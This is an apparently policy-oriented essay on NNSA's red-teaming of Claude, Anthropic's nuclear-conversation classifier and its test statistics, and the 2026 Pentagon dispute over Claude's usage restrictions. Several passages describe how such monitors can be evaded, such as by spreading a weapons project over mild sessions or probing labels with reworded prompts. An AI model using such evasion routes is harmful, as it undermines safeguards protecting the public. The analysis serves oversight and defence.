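A cleared employee may be able to read the full report at a government site and learn exactly why the model failed. The employee can't explain it to the engineers who have to fix the model, because those engineers have neither the clearance nor the assigned need to know. The ban covers documents, conversation, and even hints such as "look again at the third answer," because they reveal something about the findings.

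The employee can't easily make the repair alone either. Engineers usually change a model's behaviour by adding training examples or adjusting a filter, and colleagues review these changes. An example written to stop the model from revealing a particular fact would probably contain that fact. Even a filter that blocks one unusual phrase shows anyone who reads the code that the phrase is important.

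The company can block the whole subject instead of the dangerous detail. This protects the secret, but the model would then refuse ordinary questions from students, reactor engineers and historians. The cleared employee could instead look for a public example that triggers the same failure. If a model reveals too much whenever a user pretends to be checking a textbook, the company's engineers can reproduce the failure with a question about mining explosives and use that example to fix it. This works for weaknesses in the model's general behaviour, but not for a gap that exists only in one secret area.

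Clearing the engineers would remove some of the difficulty, but they would also need a place to work with the secrets, and the finished product would still go to uncleared colleagues and the public. Intelligence agencies face a similar problem when they warn companies about hackers. They often split a report in two, with the full account above a "tear line" and a version for wider distribution below it. A 2013 executive order directed agencies to produce more unclassified reports on cyber threats to specific American targets, and to speed up clearances for staff at companies that run critical infrastructure. Nuclear findings are harder to split this way. A company can use a hacker's internet address without knowing how the government found it, but its engineers would find it hard to block a dangerous answer without being told what it is.

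### When secrets reach the wrong people

Mistakes will happen in an arrangement like this. A cleared employee could say too much in a meeting, or a reviewer could miss a classified sentence in a summary. When classified information reaches a computer that isn't approved for it, security officers call that a spill.

Contractors have to report a suspected spill to the government promptly, and without repeating the secret over ordinary email. Security staff then isolate the affected computers, trace every copy and find out who saw it. Deleted data often remains on a drive, so they may have to wipe or destroy the equipment. They usually interview uncleared people who saw the secret, warn them not to repeat it and ask them to sign a statement that they understand. The main criminal offences require knowledge or intent, so an engineer who received a secret by accident is unlikely to have committed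 one. Passing it on after the warning would be much more serious.

The employer can also face a fine for a spill of classified information. In October 2006, police found USB drives and printed pages from the laboratory at a home in Los Alamos. A subcontractor's employee had taken them while working at the laboratory, where she had been scanning classified archives. The next year, the Department of Energy proposed a $3 million fine against the University of California, which had managed the laboratory for most of the period in question.

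An AI company would find it unusually difficult to clean up a spill of classified information. Its systems automatically copy conversations and documents between data centres, and some of this text may enter a training set. If a model has learned from the text, engineers have no dependable way to remove one fact from its weights. They can train it to withhold the fact, but people often find ways around such training. To be certain the fact was gone, the company would have to go back to a version of the model from before the spill, which could be very expensive and take months of work.

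Asking a company to delete a secret can also confirm it. Suppose a model gives an ordinary customer a correct weapons fact, and the conversation sits unnoticed among millions of others. If an official asks the company to destroy that conversation, everyone involved learns that it matters, but saying nothing leaves the secret on an unprotected server. If the company has signed a security agreement with the government, a few cleared employees could quietly remove the conversation, along with enough others to hide which one mattered.

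### Deciding on a release from a summary

Executives have to decide whether to release a model even if they can't see the evidence behind a nuclear finding. The Opus 4.6 system card describes how Anthropic makes such decisions. Teams that specialise in biology, cyber attacks and the pace of AI development wrote a report on the model's capabilities. Another team reviewed and criticised the report, and then the chief executive and the company's Responsible Scaling Officer decided which safeguards the model needed.

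The critics matter most in this process, but they can do the least with a finding from NNSA. In biology, they can ask why a grader was so generous or whether the questions were too easy. If NNSA reports that a model scored "low", they can't examine the questions, the grades or the experts' disagreements. The chief executive would need a clearance to do so, and Anthropic hasn't said whether either decision-maker has one. Secrecy has caused Anthropic trouble even in biology. In the Opus 4.5 card, it partly blamed "information access restrictions" for its limited understanding of the people who might misuse a model in state weapons programmes.

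A company can still ask useful questions without touching on classified information. These include which version NNSA tested, whether that version could refuse to answer, what kind of adversary the testers had in mind, and whether they compared the model with public sources. The company can also ask how far the experts disagreed, because a rating of "low" from three experts who disagreed means something different from the same rating agreed on by twenty.

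The company could also check the reliability of NNSA's testing by submitting the same model twice under different names, or by including an old and much weaker model without saying so. If the identical copies received very different scores, the scores would be too noisy to rely on. If the weak model beat the strong one, the test or the way staff ran it would be flawed. There is no public evidence that any company has tried this. NNSA might object to being deceived, but it could agree to the checks in advance without knowing when they would come.

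If doubts remain, the company can assume the worse case. Anthropic did this with Opus 4, releasing it with stronger safeguards because biology tests couldn't rule out a dangerous level of capability. The same approach would work for an unclear nuclear finding, although users with legitimate nuclear questions would get more refusals.

None of this helps if the people who decide what to keep secret have poor judgement or something to hide. Oliver Stephenson, who works on AI policy at the Federation of American Scientists, raised this concern in WIRED's 2025 report on Anthropic's nuclear safeguard. He welcomed cooperation between companies and the government but warned that classification makes everyone else place great trust in the people making the hidden decisions.

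His worry has some historical support. After a US bomber crashed in 1948, the widows of three civilians on board sued for the accident report. The Air Force refused to hand it over, saying it would reveal secret equipment, and the Supreme Court upheld the refusal in *United States v. Reynolds* (1953) without reading the report. The government released it decades later. It described maintenance failures and, by the families' account, contained no real secrets. Officials also have an incentive to withhold harmless facts, since they can lose their careers for releasing a secret but rarely suffer for withholding too much.

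NNSA has no obvious commercial reason to make a model look safer than it is. But it wants to use commercial AI in its own work, so it has a reason to stay on good terms with developers. A government in a dispute with a company could be tempted to make the company's model look more dangerous than it is, and the company would find it hard to rebut an unfavourable finding that it couldn't examine.

If someone with a clearance and no stake in the result checked NNSA's summaries, others would have to take less on trust. Authorised holders of classified information can already challenge its classification, and a cleared employee could at least tell the company's chief executive whether NNSA's summary fairly reflects the full report. The public would need someone more independent, such as the Government Accountability Office, which works for Congress, has cleared staff and has audited the nuclear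 weapons programme for decades. It could compare NNSA's summaries with the test records and publish only whether they agree.

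## How a safeguard was built from unclassified indicators

Weapons experts who are not allowed to say which of a model's answers are correct can sometimes say which subjects to watch for. NNSA did this for Anthropic, which then built a classifier that labels conversations with Claude about nuclear matters as concerning or benign. Anthropic announced the classifier on 21 August 2025. It published a short account of how it built the classifier, with a few test results, but NNSA has published nothing comparable.

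### From a list to a classifier

NNSA drew on its year of red-teaming Claude to write a list of risk indicators, signs that distinguish a conversation about developing a nuclear weapon from one about nuclear energy, medicine or policy. Anthropic says NNSA wrote the list "at a classification level such that it could be shared" with the company's team. The list could therefore be controlled unclassified information, which would explain why neither NNSA nor Anthropic has published it.

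An indicator can describe suspicious behavior without revealing a secret. The bakery in the earlier example could keep its recipe private and still ask the AI company to watch for anyone who asks both how long the dough rests and how to copy a rival's biscuits without getting caught. NNSA's list may similarly combine technical subjects with signs of a user's purpose, but its format isn't public.

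Anthropic's policy and safeguards teams turned the list into a classifier that works in real time, much like a spam filter. The company hasn't explained how they built it. They could have given an existing language model written instructions, or trained a new one on examples. Axios reported that Anthropic used synthetic prompts to train and test the classifier, which suggests they trained a new model.

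Anthropic had described a way of doing this six months earlier, in a paper that Simon Willison (2025) quotes in *Constitutional Classifiers*. Researchers write a "constitution", a set of rules about permitted and restricted content, and use it to generate synthetic examples for training the classifier. When a new threat appears, they change the rules and generate more examples. With NNSA's indicators as the rules, Anthropic could have produced thousands of training conversations without seeing a classified one. It hasn't confirmed that it built the nuclear classifier this way.

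### Invented conversations

Testing the classifier was harder because NNSA and Anthropic each had material they couldn't show the other. NNSA had to keep its classified questions secret, though they would have been the best test of whether the classifier detected serious weapons inquiries. Anthropic had to protect its users' data, so it couldn't share the real conversations that would have best shown whether the classifier wrongly flagged innocent users. Anthropic says these limits on sharing were a bigger challenge than the technology.

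NNSA and Anthropic got around this obstacle by using invented conversations. NNSA supplied some example prompts, and Anthropic used them to generate hundreds more, some concerning and some harmless. FedScoop's *Anthropic developing a new tool to detect concerning AI talk* gives the number as more than 300. Anthropic ran the prompts through the classifier and sent the results to NNSA, whose staff checked that the scores matched the expected labels. Anthropic then used their feedback to refine the classifier, and they repeated the process.

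NNSA staff could read these prompts without seeing anything a customer had written. Their feedback also revealed little, because they judged whether a question was worrying, not whether an answer was true. If an official agrees that a question about some process is concerning, the company learns that the process matters but not how to carry it out.

Even so, a label can be revealing. Suppose Anthropic expects a prompt to be harmless and NNSA says it is harmful. An uncleared engineer would then know that something in the prompt worries weapons experts. By submitting slightly different versions, the engineer could work out which words are responsible, just as the AI company in the bakery example could recover individual grades from repeated totals. To prevent this, a careful official might leave Anthropic's wrong label uncorrected, and the classifier would then learn the mistake. It isn't known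 whether NNSA ever faced this choice.

### What the test results imply

In preliminary tests on synthetic prompts, the classifier caught 94.8% of the harmful ones and flagged none of the benign ones. Overall, 96.2% of its labels were correct. Axios initially misreported the errors as benign conversations labelled harmful, and later corrected its story.

Anthropic gave these results as percentages without the underlying counts, but the counts can be estimated. Since the classifier made no mistakes on benign prompts, all its errors were harmful prompts that it missed. These were 5.2% of the harmful prompts and 3.8% of all prompts. If *h* is the harmful share of the test set, then:

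0.052 × *h* = 0.038, so *h* ≈ 0.73

About 73% of the prompts were therefore harmful. A set of 300 would have contained about 219 harmful prompts and 81 benign ones. The smallest set above 300 that fits both rounded percentages has 312 prompts, of which the classifier missed 12. This assumes that Anthropic calculated its percentages from the whole set that FedScoop describes.

A perfect score on 81 benign prompts is compatible with a false-positive rate as high as 3.7%, or one benign conversation in 27. That is the 95% upper limit given by the usual shortcut for a run with no errors, which is to divide 3 by the number of trials. A classifier that wrongly flags a fraction *f* of benign conversations has a (1 − *f*)^81 chance of getting through all 81 without a mistake, which is 44% for a false-positive rate of 1%.

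The safeguard missed 12 of about 230 harmful prompts, but with a sample this small, its true miss rate could plausibly be anywhere from 3% to 9%.

These margins account only for chance, not for the possibility that real users write differently from the synthetic prompts or that Anthropic refined the classifier on the same prompts it used for the final score. The company describes repeated rounds of testing and refinement but doesn't say whether it used new prompts for the final test. If it didn't, the score is probably too high, because the classifier had already been adjusted to those prompts.

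Anthropic called the results preliminary but said they suggested the system "would not flag legitimate educational, medical, or research discussions as concerning". About 80 invented prompts can't support such a broad claim, and Anthropic soon found that the system did flag some legitimate discussions by real users.

The 96% figure in the announcement is the least useful of the three, because it depends on the mix of prompts. Almost three-quarters of the test prompts were harmful, but almost all real conversations are harmless. In real traffic, a classifier that never flagged anything could be more than 99.9% accurate.

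### How false alarms can swamp real ones

Anthropic hasn't published how many nuclear conversations Claude has, or how many of them are harmful. If, for example, there were a million, one in 10,000 were harmful, and the classifier did as well as in the test, it would catch about 95 of the 100 harmful conversations. The number of harmless conversations it flagged, out of the other 999,900, would depend on its false-positive rate.

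| False-positive rate | False alarms | Real detections | Share of flags that are real |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3.7% | about 37,000 | 95 | 1 in 390 |
| 1% | about 10,000 | 95 | 1 in 106 |
| 0.1% | about 1,000 | 95 | 1 in 12 |
| 0.01% | about 100 | 95 | About half |

Anthropic's test can't distinguish between these rates. To show with 95% confidence that the rate was below 0.01%, the classifier would have to label about 30,000 benign prompts without a mistake, far more than NNSA staff could reasonably check by hand.

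The result depends just as much on the assumed share of harmful conversations. If one in 100 were harmful, about a fifth of the flags would be correct even at the highest false-positive rate in the table. If only one in a million were harmful, the lowest rate would still produce about 100 false alarms for each real case.

Anthropic could estimate the classifier's maximum false-positive rate with data it already has. Because nearly all conversations are harmless, the false-positive rate can't be much higher than the share of conversations the classifier flags. If it flags one nuclear conversation in 5,000, its false-positive rate is about 0.02% at most. The company could publish that number without revealing any user's conversation or any of NNSA's indicators.

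How much a false alarm matters depends on what happens after a conversation is flagged. Anthropic and NNSA designed the classifier to let discussions of nuclear energy through, so Semafor's *Anthropic develops anti-nuke AI tool* (2025) misstated its purpose in reporting that it can block concerning conversations, "like those about building nuclear reactors". Anthropic describes monitoring and labelling, and doesn't say that the classifier blocks anything. If a flag only leads to further review, an innocent user loses some privacy but still gets an answer, and a malicious one may get an answer too.

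### The classifier in use

When Anthropic announced the classifier, the company was already using it to monitor an unspecified percentage of Claude's traffic as an "experimental addition" to its other safeguards. Anthropic said the classifier worked well but gave no figures for its performance on real conversations, which the company described as more complex and surprising than the synthetic ones.

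When events in the Middle East drew attention to nuclear weapons, the classifier flagged conversations in which people were only discussing the news. Anthropic doesn't name the events, but Israel and the United States had bombed Iranian nuclear sites in June. The company corrected the mistakes with hierarchical summarisation, a second automated step that reviews several flagged conversations together, which gave it enough context to identify these as harmless.

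These false alarms come in bursts because many people ask about the same event in the same week, so an average false-positive rate understates the rate in the worst weeks. But a burst may also be easier to dismiss, since many similar questions about one airstrike are more obviously a reaction to the news than any one of them alone.

A second step that reviews flagged conversations can make a poor classifier usable. Suppose that in the illustration above, this step dismissed 99% of the false alarms and kept 95% of the real detections. These percentages are invented, because Anthropic hasn't published any for this step. At the highest false-positive rate, false alarms would fall from 37,000 to 370, and 90 of the 95 real detections would remain. About one flag in five would then be real, instead of one in 390. The second step can't recover a harmful conversation that the classifier missed, so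 someone who spread a weapons project over many sessions, each too mild to be flagged, could get past both steps.

Anthropic also described an accidental test, in which the classifier flagged deliberately concerning prompts from the company's own red-teamers, who were doing routine work and didn't know it was running. This is more convincing than the synthetic test in one respect, because the red-teamers weren't writing prompts with the classifier in mind. However, Anthropic doesn't say how many prompts they sent or whether any got through. The red-teamers also had no reason to disguise their prompts, whereas a foreign weapons programme would assume that a detector existed and disguise its questions.

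The only correct detections that Anthropic described were of the red-teamers' prompts. It didn't say whether the classifier had caught a real attempt to get help with a weapon.

The AI Now Institute's *Anthropic Has a Plan* repeats Khlaaf's point that the classifier is moot if Claude never had access to nuclear secrets. This is a good objection to the classifier as a way to prevent leaks, but the classifier can also show that someone is looking for secrets. A warning that a customer is trying to design a weapon would be valuable even if everything Claude told them was wrong. This kind of detection would be much less useful if people planning a weapon avoid discussing it with an American company's chatbot.

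### What secrecy leaves out

The 94.8% detection rate measures how well the classifier agrees with the material NNSA could share, not how well it recognises everything that would worry a weapons designer. Anthropic based both the classifier and the test on NNSA's indicators and example prompts, so a subject missing from one was probably missing from the other, and the classifier could overlook it and still score 100%.

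Some subjects may be missing because naming them would reveal a secret. Suppose the bakery's biscuits depend on freezing the dough, which no rival has guessed. The bakery can't put freezing on its list of warning signs without revealing the secret, so nobody notices the customer who keeps asking about freezers. An NNSA official who reviewed Anthropic's prompts might notice such a gap and be unable to mention it.

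This probably makes the classifier better at spotting beginners than experts. Beginners ask about things that have been in books for decades, and NNSA can safely list those. A government with an advanced programme has a much better chance of building a weapon, but it is more likely to ask about problems that the open literature doesn't cover, where the list is likely to be thinnest.

The transcripts in which Claude came closest to giving NNSA's testers something dangerous would be excellent training material for a classifier, but any that contain secrets have to stay on a classified computer. A classifier trained on those might memorise parts of the text, and it would run on commercial servers maintained by uncleared engineers.

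A safeguard that blocks questions could leak secrets even without memorising any text. If a company blocked one question and answered an almost identical one, a user could infer that the difference mattered. Silent monitoring gives users no such clue, which is a reason to prefer it to blocking for the most sensitive subjects, though the company must then rely on the model itself to refuse.

Secrecy also makes it harder to fix mistakes. Anthropic can examine the dozen or so harmful prompts that the classifier missed, because it knows their expected labels. But it may not be able to learn why a weapons expert considers a particular prompt harmful. An engineer who knew the reason could write a hundred variations and train the classifier on all of them. Without it, the engineer might train the classifier to react to an irrelevant word, so that it catches the original prompt but misses the same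 question in different words.

NNSA could check for gaps in the list without naming them. Its staff would write several hundred prompts using everything they know, run a copy of the classifier on a classified computer, and tell Anthropic only the percentage it caught. That single figure would reveal very little about the prompts. If the detection rate fell from 94.8% to 60%, Anthropic would know that the list had serious gaps, and NNSA could decide whether to declassify another indicator or two. There is no public evidence that NNSA and Anthropic have done this.

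A list of warning signs also goes out of date. NNSA may learn from classified intelligence that foreign programmes have become interested in a new subject, but it would have to clear any new indicator for release before Anthropic could use it. Neither organisation has announced an update since August 2025. President Trump's 2026 order against the company makes it less certain that NNSA still provides updates.

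Anthropic describes the indicators as signs of weapons development, so they may not cover someone planning to steal nuclear material or sabotage a power plant. Indicators for those crimes would be difficult to write. The Frontier Model Forum notes that it is hard to identify knowledge in this area that is harmful in itself, because the methods are much like those used to attack other infrastructure. Details of a particular plant's security would make better warning signs, but they may be sensitive or classified, depending on the country and the plant, and no single agency could supply a complete list.

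### Other ways to build a safeguard

Without a list from NNSA, a company could block almost every nuclear question. This would cover many subjects that NNSA can't name, and it wouldn't reveal which ones matter, but it would also block questions from legitimate users.

Biology gives some idea of how much a broad safeguard can inconvenience users. In *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) writes that a "sometimes comically" broad range of biology questions causes Anthropic's Fable 5 to hand the user over to Opus 4.8, a less capable model. Doing the same for nuclear questions would be less annoying than a refusal, but useful only if the weaker model really lacked the dangerous knowledge.

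Companies can make exceptions for customers they trust. In 2025, Anthropic said it gave some users models without certain output restrictions after manually checking that their organisations were legitimate, complied with its policies and kept information secure. Reactor companies and university departments could qualify for a nuclear exemption, but a schoolteacher or an independent historian probably couldn't. Checks on an organisation also might not expose a weapons researcher with a post at a respectable university.

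Another approach is to remove dangerous documents from the training data, so the model never learns what they contain. The Frontier Model Forum considers this promising but says its effectiveness is still an open question. It cites *Deep Ignorance*, a 2025 study in which researchers filtered material related to biological threats out of a small model's training data. The filtered model was hard to retrain on the subject, but it could still use dangerous information included in a prompt.

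Unlike a classifier, filtering the training data still works if someone steals the model's weights. The thief could run the model without the classifier, but the model would still lack the information that was filtered out. The same is true when developers publish the weights.

For nuclear weapons, however, filtering training data would miss the same things the classifier misses. A company could screen documents with NNSA's indicators, but it wouldn't recognise a secret that the indicators don't mention. The company also couldn't remove the physics and engineering from which a capable model might work out the rest, because people need those subjects for other purposes. When the indicators change, the company can update a classifier fairly quickly, but it might have to retrain the whole model to apply a new filter.

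The Forum also suggests reducing the amount of sensitive information that models can find in public sources. The civilian nuclear industry has traditionally been open about safety and operations. This was less risky when people had to request documents and piece the details together by hand. A model can search and combine them in minutes. Publishing less would help with future documents but not with those already in circulation, and local residents would know less about nearby plants.

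The most ambitious option is to build the classifier inside a weapons laboratory. Cleared staff could train it on real transcripts and on subjects too sensitive for an unclassified list, and could explain its mistakes to one another. This would remove almost all the limits described above, but they would apply again if the laboratory tried to give the finished classifier to a company.

A classification reviewer would have to approve the release of the file of weights, but can't read it like a report. Researchers have repeatedly recovered passages of training text from finished language models. Even if no text could be recovered, anyone with the file could run millions of questions through the model and compare the scores. Small changes in wording that produced large changes in score would point to the secrets. A reviewer therefore seems unlikely to approve the release.

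The laboratory could keep the classifier and label conversations for the company instead. That would mean sending users' conversations to a nuclear weapons agency, which the synthetic prompts were meant to avoid. Even if the company sent only the few conversations it found most suspicious, and told users so in its terms of service, the company's staff would learn something from each label about what NNSA considers important.

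A classifier built from classified information would be more useful for testing Anthropic's classifier. The laboratory could run both on a large set of synthetic prompts and report only how often they disagreed. Its classifier could label far more prompts than people can, so Anthropic would get a much better estimate of its own classifier's misses and false alarms while the classified information stayed at the laboratory.

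### Sharing the method with other developers

Anthropic promised to share its approach with the Frontier Model Forum, whose members also include Google, Microsoft, OpenAI, Amazon and Meta. Anthropic hoped the partnership would be a "blueprint" that any developer could follow with NNSA, and a spokesperson told FedScoop that other companies could easily implement the tool.

The engineering is probably easy for a large developer. The method needs a language model to write examples, a classifier to learn from them and someone at NNSA to check the labels. Only NNSA can provide the checks, and presumably it also decides who may have the indicators. A company could copy Anthropic's method without the checks or the indicators, but it would be guessing what to look for. Developers that publish their weights have a further problem, because users can run the model on their own computers without the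 classifier.

No other developer has publicly said that it uses the method or NNSA's indicators. The Frontier Model Forum's publications don't report any adoption either. Its January 2026 research update on nuclear security mentions classifiers that flag keywords as one possible safeguard and links to Anthropic's account. But it says there is still uncertainty about which safeguards developers should build, and it lists shared threat models and unclassified evaluations among future tasks. The newsroom on the Forum's page about its nuclear work lists only the Axios story about Anthropic's announcement.

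The Forum has been more productive in other fields. In February 2026, its *FMF Information-Sharing of Frontier AI Threats and Vulnerabilities* reported that member companies had exchanged collections of jailbreaks (prompts that get around a model's safeguards) and improved safety protocols. Through the same arrangement, the Forum developed guidance and test data for handling biology and cybersecurity questions that could serve good or bad purposes. The report mentioned no nuclear equivalent. The Forum's *Publications* page, whose latest entry is from July 2026, lists several papers on biology but only one item with a nuclear title, the January update.

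This public record could be incomplete. Chris Meserole (2026), the Forum's director, told a congressional subcommittee in June that the Forum keeps a private channel for sharing information about AI capabilities, vulnerabilities and threats. The agreement behind that channel covers nuclear risks, and the Forum says it plans to share some tools that are too sensitive to publish. Other developers could therefore have received Anthropic's method, and could even be using it, without saying so. They would have a reason not to, since announcing a detector warns people to avoid it. But Anthropic announced its own, and a competitor that had built one with NNSA could have expected similar publicity.

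Anthropic has also published little about the classifier's performance since 2025. It hasn't released a newer detection rate, the share of traffic covered or the number of conversations flagged. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), a report on misuse of Claude that the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026, covers seven areas of harm, including biological misuse and conventional weapons development but not nuclear weapons.

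The most reassuring explanation is that nobody seriously tried to get nuclear help from Claude. The report includes only the most notable and novel cases, so minor ones may have been left out. The classifier may also have missed an attempt, or Anthropic may have caught one and passed it to the authorities without publishing it. Secrecy would be more likely in a nuclear case than in any of the seven areas the report covers, because describing what the person asked could reveal what NNSA had told the company to look for.

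## How the government grants and withdraws cooperation

Anthropic can't keep its nuclear classifier up to date without NNSA, and the government can order NNSA to stop helping at any time. No US law requires NNSA to test commercial models for nuclear risk or companies to submit them. A presidential memorandum ordered NNSA to run such tests, but President Trump rescinded it after 19 months, in June 2026. He had already ordered agencies to stop using the products of Anthropic, the only company whose models NNSA is publicly known to have tested for this risk.

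### The rules behind government testing

President Biden signed the memorandum, known as NSM-25, in October 2024. It told NNSA to build tests and finish them quickly, and required the Department of Energy to send the President an assessment at least once a year, summarising the findings on each model and recommending any corrective action. The White House would therefore have noticed if testing had lapsed. NNSA had started testing Claude six months before the signing, so it evidently didn't need the memorandum's permission. Rescinding the memorandum ended the requirement to test but left NNSA able to continue.

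In November 2024 the Commerce Department formed the inter-agency Testing Risks of AI for National Security (TRAINS) Taskforce. The AI Safety Institute at NIST chaired the group, whose subjects included nuclear and radiological security. Its first members included the Departments of Defense, Energy and Homeland Security and ten of the Energy Department's laboratories. In 2025 the Trump administration renamed the institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) and kept it as the main contact for companies that want the government to test their models.

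CAISI signed agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI in May 2026. It had already renegotiated its 2024 agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI. According to NewsGhana's *US Government to Test Google, Microsoft and xAI Models Before Launch*, CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations by then, and developers often gave it models with safeguards reduced or removed. Experts from the TRAINS Taskforce could take part, so the taskforce was still active that month.

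It isn't clear how much of this work concerns nuclear weapons. The administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025 listed nuclear risks among the risks CAISI should evaluate with other agencies. But Jurnalul's *Guvernul SUA intensifică supravegherea inteligenței artificiale dezvoltate de companiile tech*, a Romanian report on the May agreements, mentions only cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons. CAISI has far fewer staff and much less computing power than the companies it tests, as Jessica Ji of Georgetown University told ABC 17 News. It would need NNSA's help for anything involving weapons secrets.

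Trump replaced NSM-25 in early June 2026 with the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026). The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) called the old memorandum outdated and said it "burdened American AI adoption with ideological mandates". The new memorandum does not mention nuclear risk. It directs the Energy Department and other agencies to form partnerships with "willing" companies, which may include joint red-teaming, but their stated purpose is to protect American AI from theft and attack. It also ordered a classified annex within 90 days, which could include a nuclear testing task.

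Michael Klare's article for the Arms Control Association, *U.S. Signals More Cautious AI Governance* (2026), interprets this memorandum and an executive order signed a few days earlier as a turn towards caution. For nuclear testing, however, the published texts suggest less caution, since the only explicit instruction to test is gone.

| Arrangement | Part in nuclear testing | Latest known status | Must companies take part? |
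|---|---|---|---|
| NSM-25, October 2024 | Ordered NNSA to test models and report yearly | Rescinded June 2026 | No |
| TRAINS Taskforce, November 2024 | Brings nuclear and other experts together | Active in May 2026 | No |
| CAISI agreements, 2024 and 2026 | Not published in detail | Active in May 2026 | No |
| NSPM-11, June 2026 | None in the public text | In force | No |
| Executive Order 14409, June 2026 | None; covers cyber capabilities | In force | No |

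The United States came closest to compulsion with an executive order of October 2023, under which the Biden administration used emergency production powers to make developers report the results of their own safety tests. The order didn't require companies to let NNSA test anything, and Trump revoked it on his first day back in office.

### The dispute over military use of Claude

The Pentagon began using Claude in March 2025 under a usage policy that Anthropic had written for government customers. That July it awarded Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI contracts worth up to $200 million each. In September the Pentagon insisted that Claude be available for "all lawful uses". Anthropic says it agreed to drop every restriction except those on mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. This is the company's account, from a court petition summarised in The Vanguard USA's *Anthropic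 seeks D.C. Circuit rehearing on supply chain label*.

The Pentagon argued that both restrictions have large grey areas and that it couldn't negotiate individual cases with a private supplier. Officials said the military's own rules determine how it may use the tools it buys. They also worried that a refusal at the wrong moment would leave the military with no substitute. Axios' *Pentagon blacklists Anthropic, labels AI company “supply chain risk”* reported that Claude was then the only AI model in use on the military's classified systems.

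Anthropic said the new contract wording, offered as a compromise, came with "legalese" that would let the Pentagon ignore the safeguards at will. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced on 26 February 2026 that the company "cannot in good conscience accede". O'Brien and Toropin (2026) report in *Trump orders federal agencies to stop using Anthropic tech* that Jack Shanahan, a retired Air Force general, called the two limits reasonable and said that language models weren't ready for use in fully autonomous weapons.

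*Trump, Anthropic feud has potential implications for NNSA* (Sarah Salem, 2026) relays a Washington Post report that the two sides fell out over whether the military could use Claude to shoot down an incoming missile in a hypothetical nuclear attack. Neither side is reported to have complained about NNSA's safety tests, which were under a separate department.

On 27 February, about an hour before the Pentagon's deadline, Trump wrote on social media that every federal agency must "IMMEDIATELY CEASE" all use of Anthropic's technology. He accused the company of trying to force the military to obey its terms of service instead of the Constitution. He allowed a six-month transition, but reports disagree about which agencies it covered. O'Brien and Toropin describe it as a concession to the Pentagon, while Salem describes it as applying to agencies generally. On Salem's account, NNSA could keep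 using the technology until late August instead of having to stop that day.

Pete Hegseth, the defense secretary, then declared Anthropic a supply chain risk, a label the government normally reserves for companies from hostile countries. He sent formal notices on 4 March under two statutes. Two days later, Salem quoted an NNSA spokesperson as saying that the Energy Department was "reviewing all existing contracts and uses of Anthropic technology". The review covered much more than nuclear testing. Livermore, for example, had arranged in 2025 to offer Claude to about 10,000 of its staff.

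### What the courts decided

Because Hegseth had used two statutes, Anthropic had to sue in two courts, and it got opposite results.

In August 2026, Judge Rita Lin in San Francisco ruled that the government had violated the First Amendment by punishing Anthropic for criticising it, and struck down one of the two designations. ABC News' *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk* (2026) quotes her finding that officials acted from "a desire to make a public example out of Anthropic", and reports that her ruling was still in effect in late September.

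A panel of the federal appeals court in Washington upheld the other designation by two votes to one on 25 September. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote that the Pentagon reasonably feared Anthropic might design Claude to refuse work that the department considered authorised and necessary. The majority had "no reason to doubt" the company's good intentions but held that they were irrelevant. Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented, arguing that the law isn't aimed at a contractor that openly enforces restrictions it has disclosed. The Pentagon may therefore keep removing Claude and bar contractors from using it in their work for the department. ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026) notes that the ruling doesn't exclude Anthropic's products from the government as a whole.

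The majority's reasoning could still matter at the Energy Department, because the heads of other agencies can also use the statute the majority interpreted. The majority relied on Anthropic's admission that it builds restrictions into Claude that stop it from doing certain tasks. A refusal to discuss weapons design is also such a restriction. Nobody in government has objected to it, but a weapons laboratory that bought Claude for its own scientists might well want it removed, and would have a precedent for treating it as a security risk.

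Anthropic asked the full appeals court on 13 October to rehear the case. The government opposed the request on 18 November, according to *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid* (Foretek, 2026). Two days later, before the court had announced a decision, Morse (2026) predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* that it would probably grant the request.

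### What became of the nuclear tests

The outcome of NNSA's review is not public. The agency doesn't appear to have commented on the review since March, and neither NNSA nor Anthropic has announced whether testing ended, paused or continued.

The order was hard to interpret partly because Trump gave it in a social media post that didn't define "use". Asking Claude to draft a report is plainly use, but NNSA could have read the order as either covering or exempting tests that attack Claude to find its weaknesses. Such tests are closer to an inspection, though they still require running the model on a government computer.

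NSPM-11 directs the heads of national security agencies to end contracts with companies that have repeatedly acted against its policies, one of which is that no supplier may be able to block or alter an AI system the military depends on. It also allows them to grant exceptions for up to a year, and its examples include "test and evaluation arrangements" and the sharing of threat intelligence. The drafters evidently thought that a ban could cover safety testing and that some of this testing would be worth continuing. NNSA's work with Anthropic would fit that exception very well. If the Energy Department has granted one, it had to notify the White House in writing but did not have to tell the public.

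The February order has not worked as a complete ban. Defense One's *NSA wants access to 'all' AI models, top official says* cites a New York Times report that the National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications and protects military networks, had obtained exceptions and was testing versions of Anthropic's Mythos model. If an agency inside the Pentagon could get an exception for hacking tools, NNSA could presumably get one for a safety test.

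But access regained this way can be lost again. In June, parts of NSA temporarily lost access to Mythos 5 because of an export control dispute between Anthropic and the administration, which later lifted the restrictions. Axios reported in *“They screwed us”: Personality clashes sent Anthropic’s models offline* (2026) that the White House had been leading efforts to improve relations with the company, and that personal differences had contributed to the new break.

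Even if a final court ruling struck down a ban, nothing in either case would oblige NNSA to assign weapons experts to test the company's next model for nuclear risks.

### What outlasts a break

If NNSA did stop cooperating in February 2026, Anthropic would have kept the risk indicators, example prompts and corrected labels it already had, unless its agreement requires it to return them. The classifier would have continued to work, since it runs on Anthropic's own systems and doesn't need NNSA's permission to check each conversation. The engineers who built it would still know how to build another.

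The company would have lost any help that required a new judgement from someone with access to the classified information. NNSA would not have tested new models, added indicators when foreign programmes changed direction, or checked whether Anthropic had labelled a difficult prompt correctly. Any employees whose clearances depended on this work would have lost them, and might have to wait months for new ones at the start of a later agreement.

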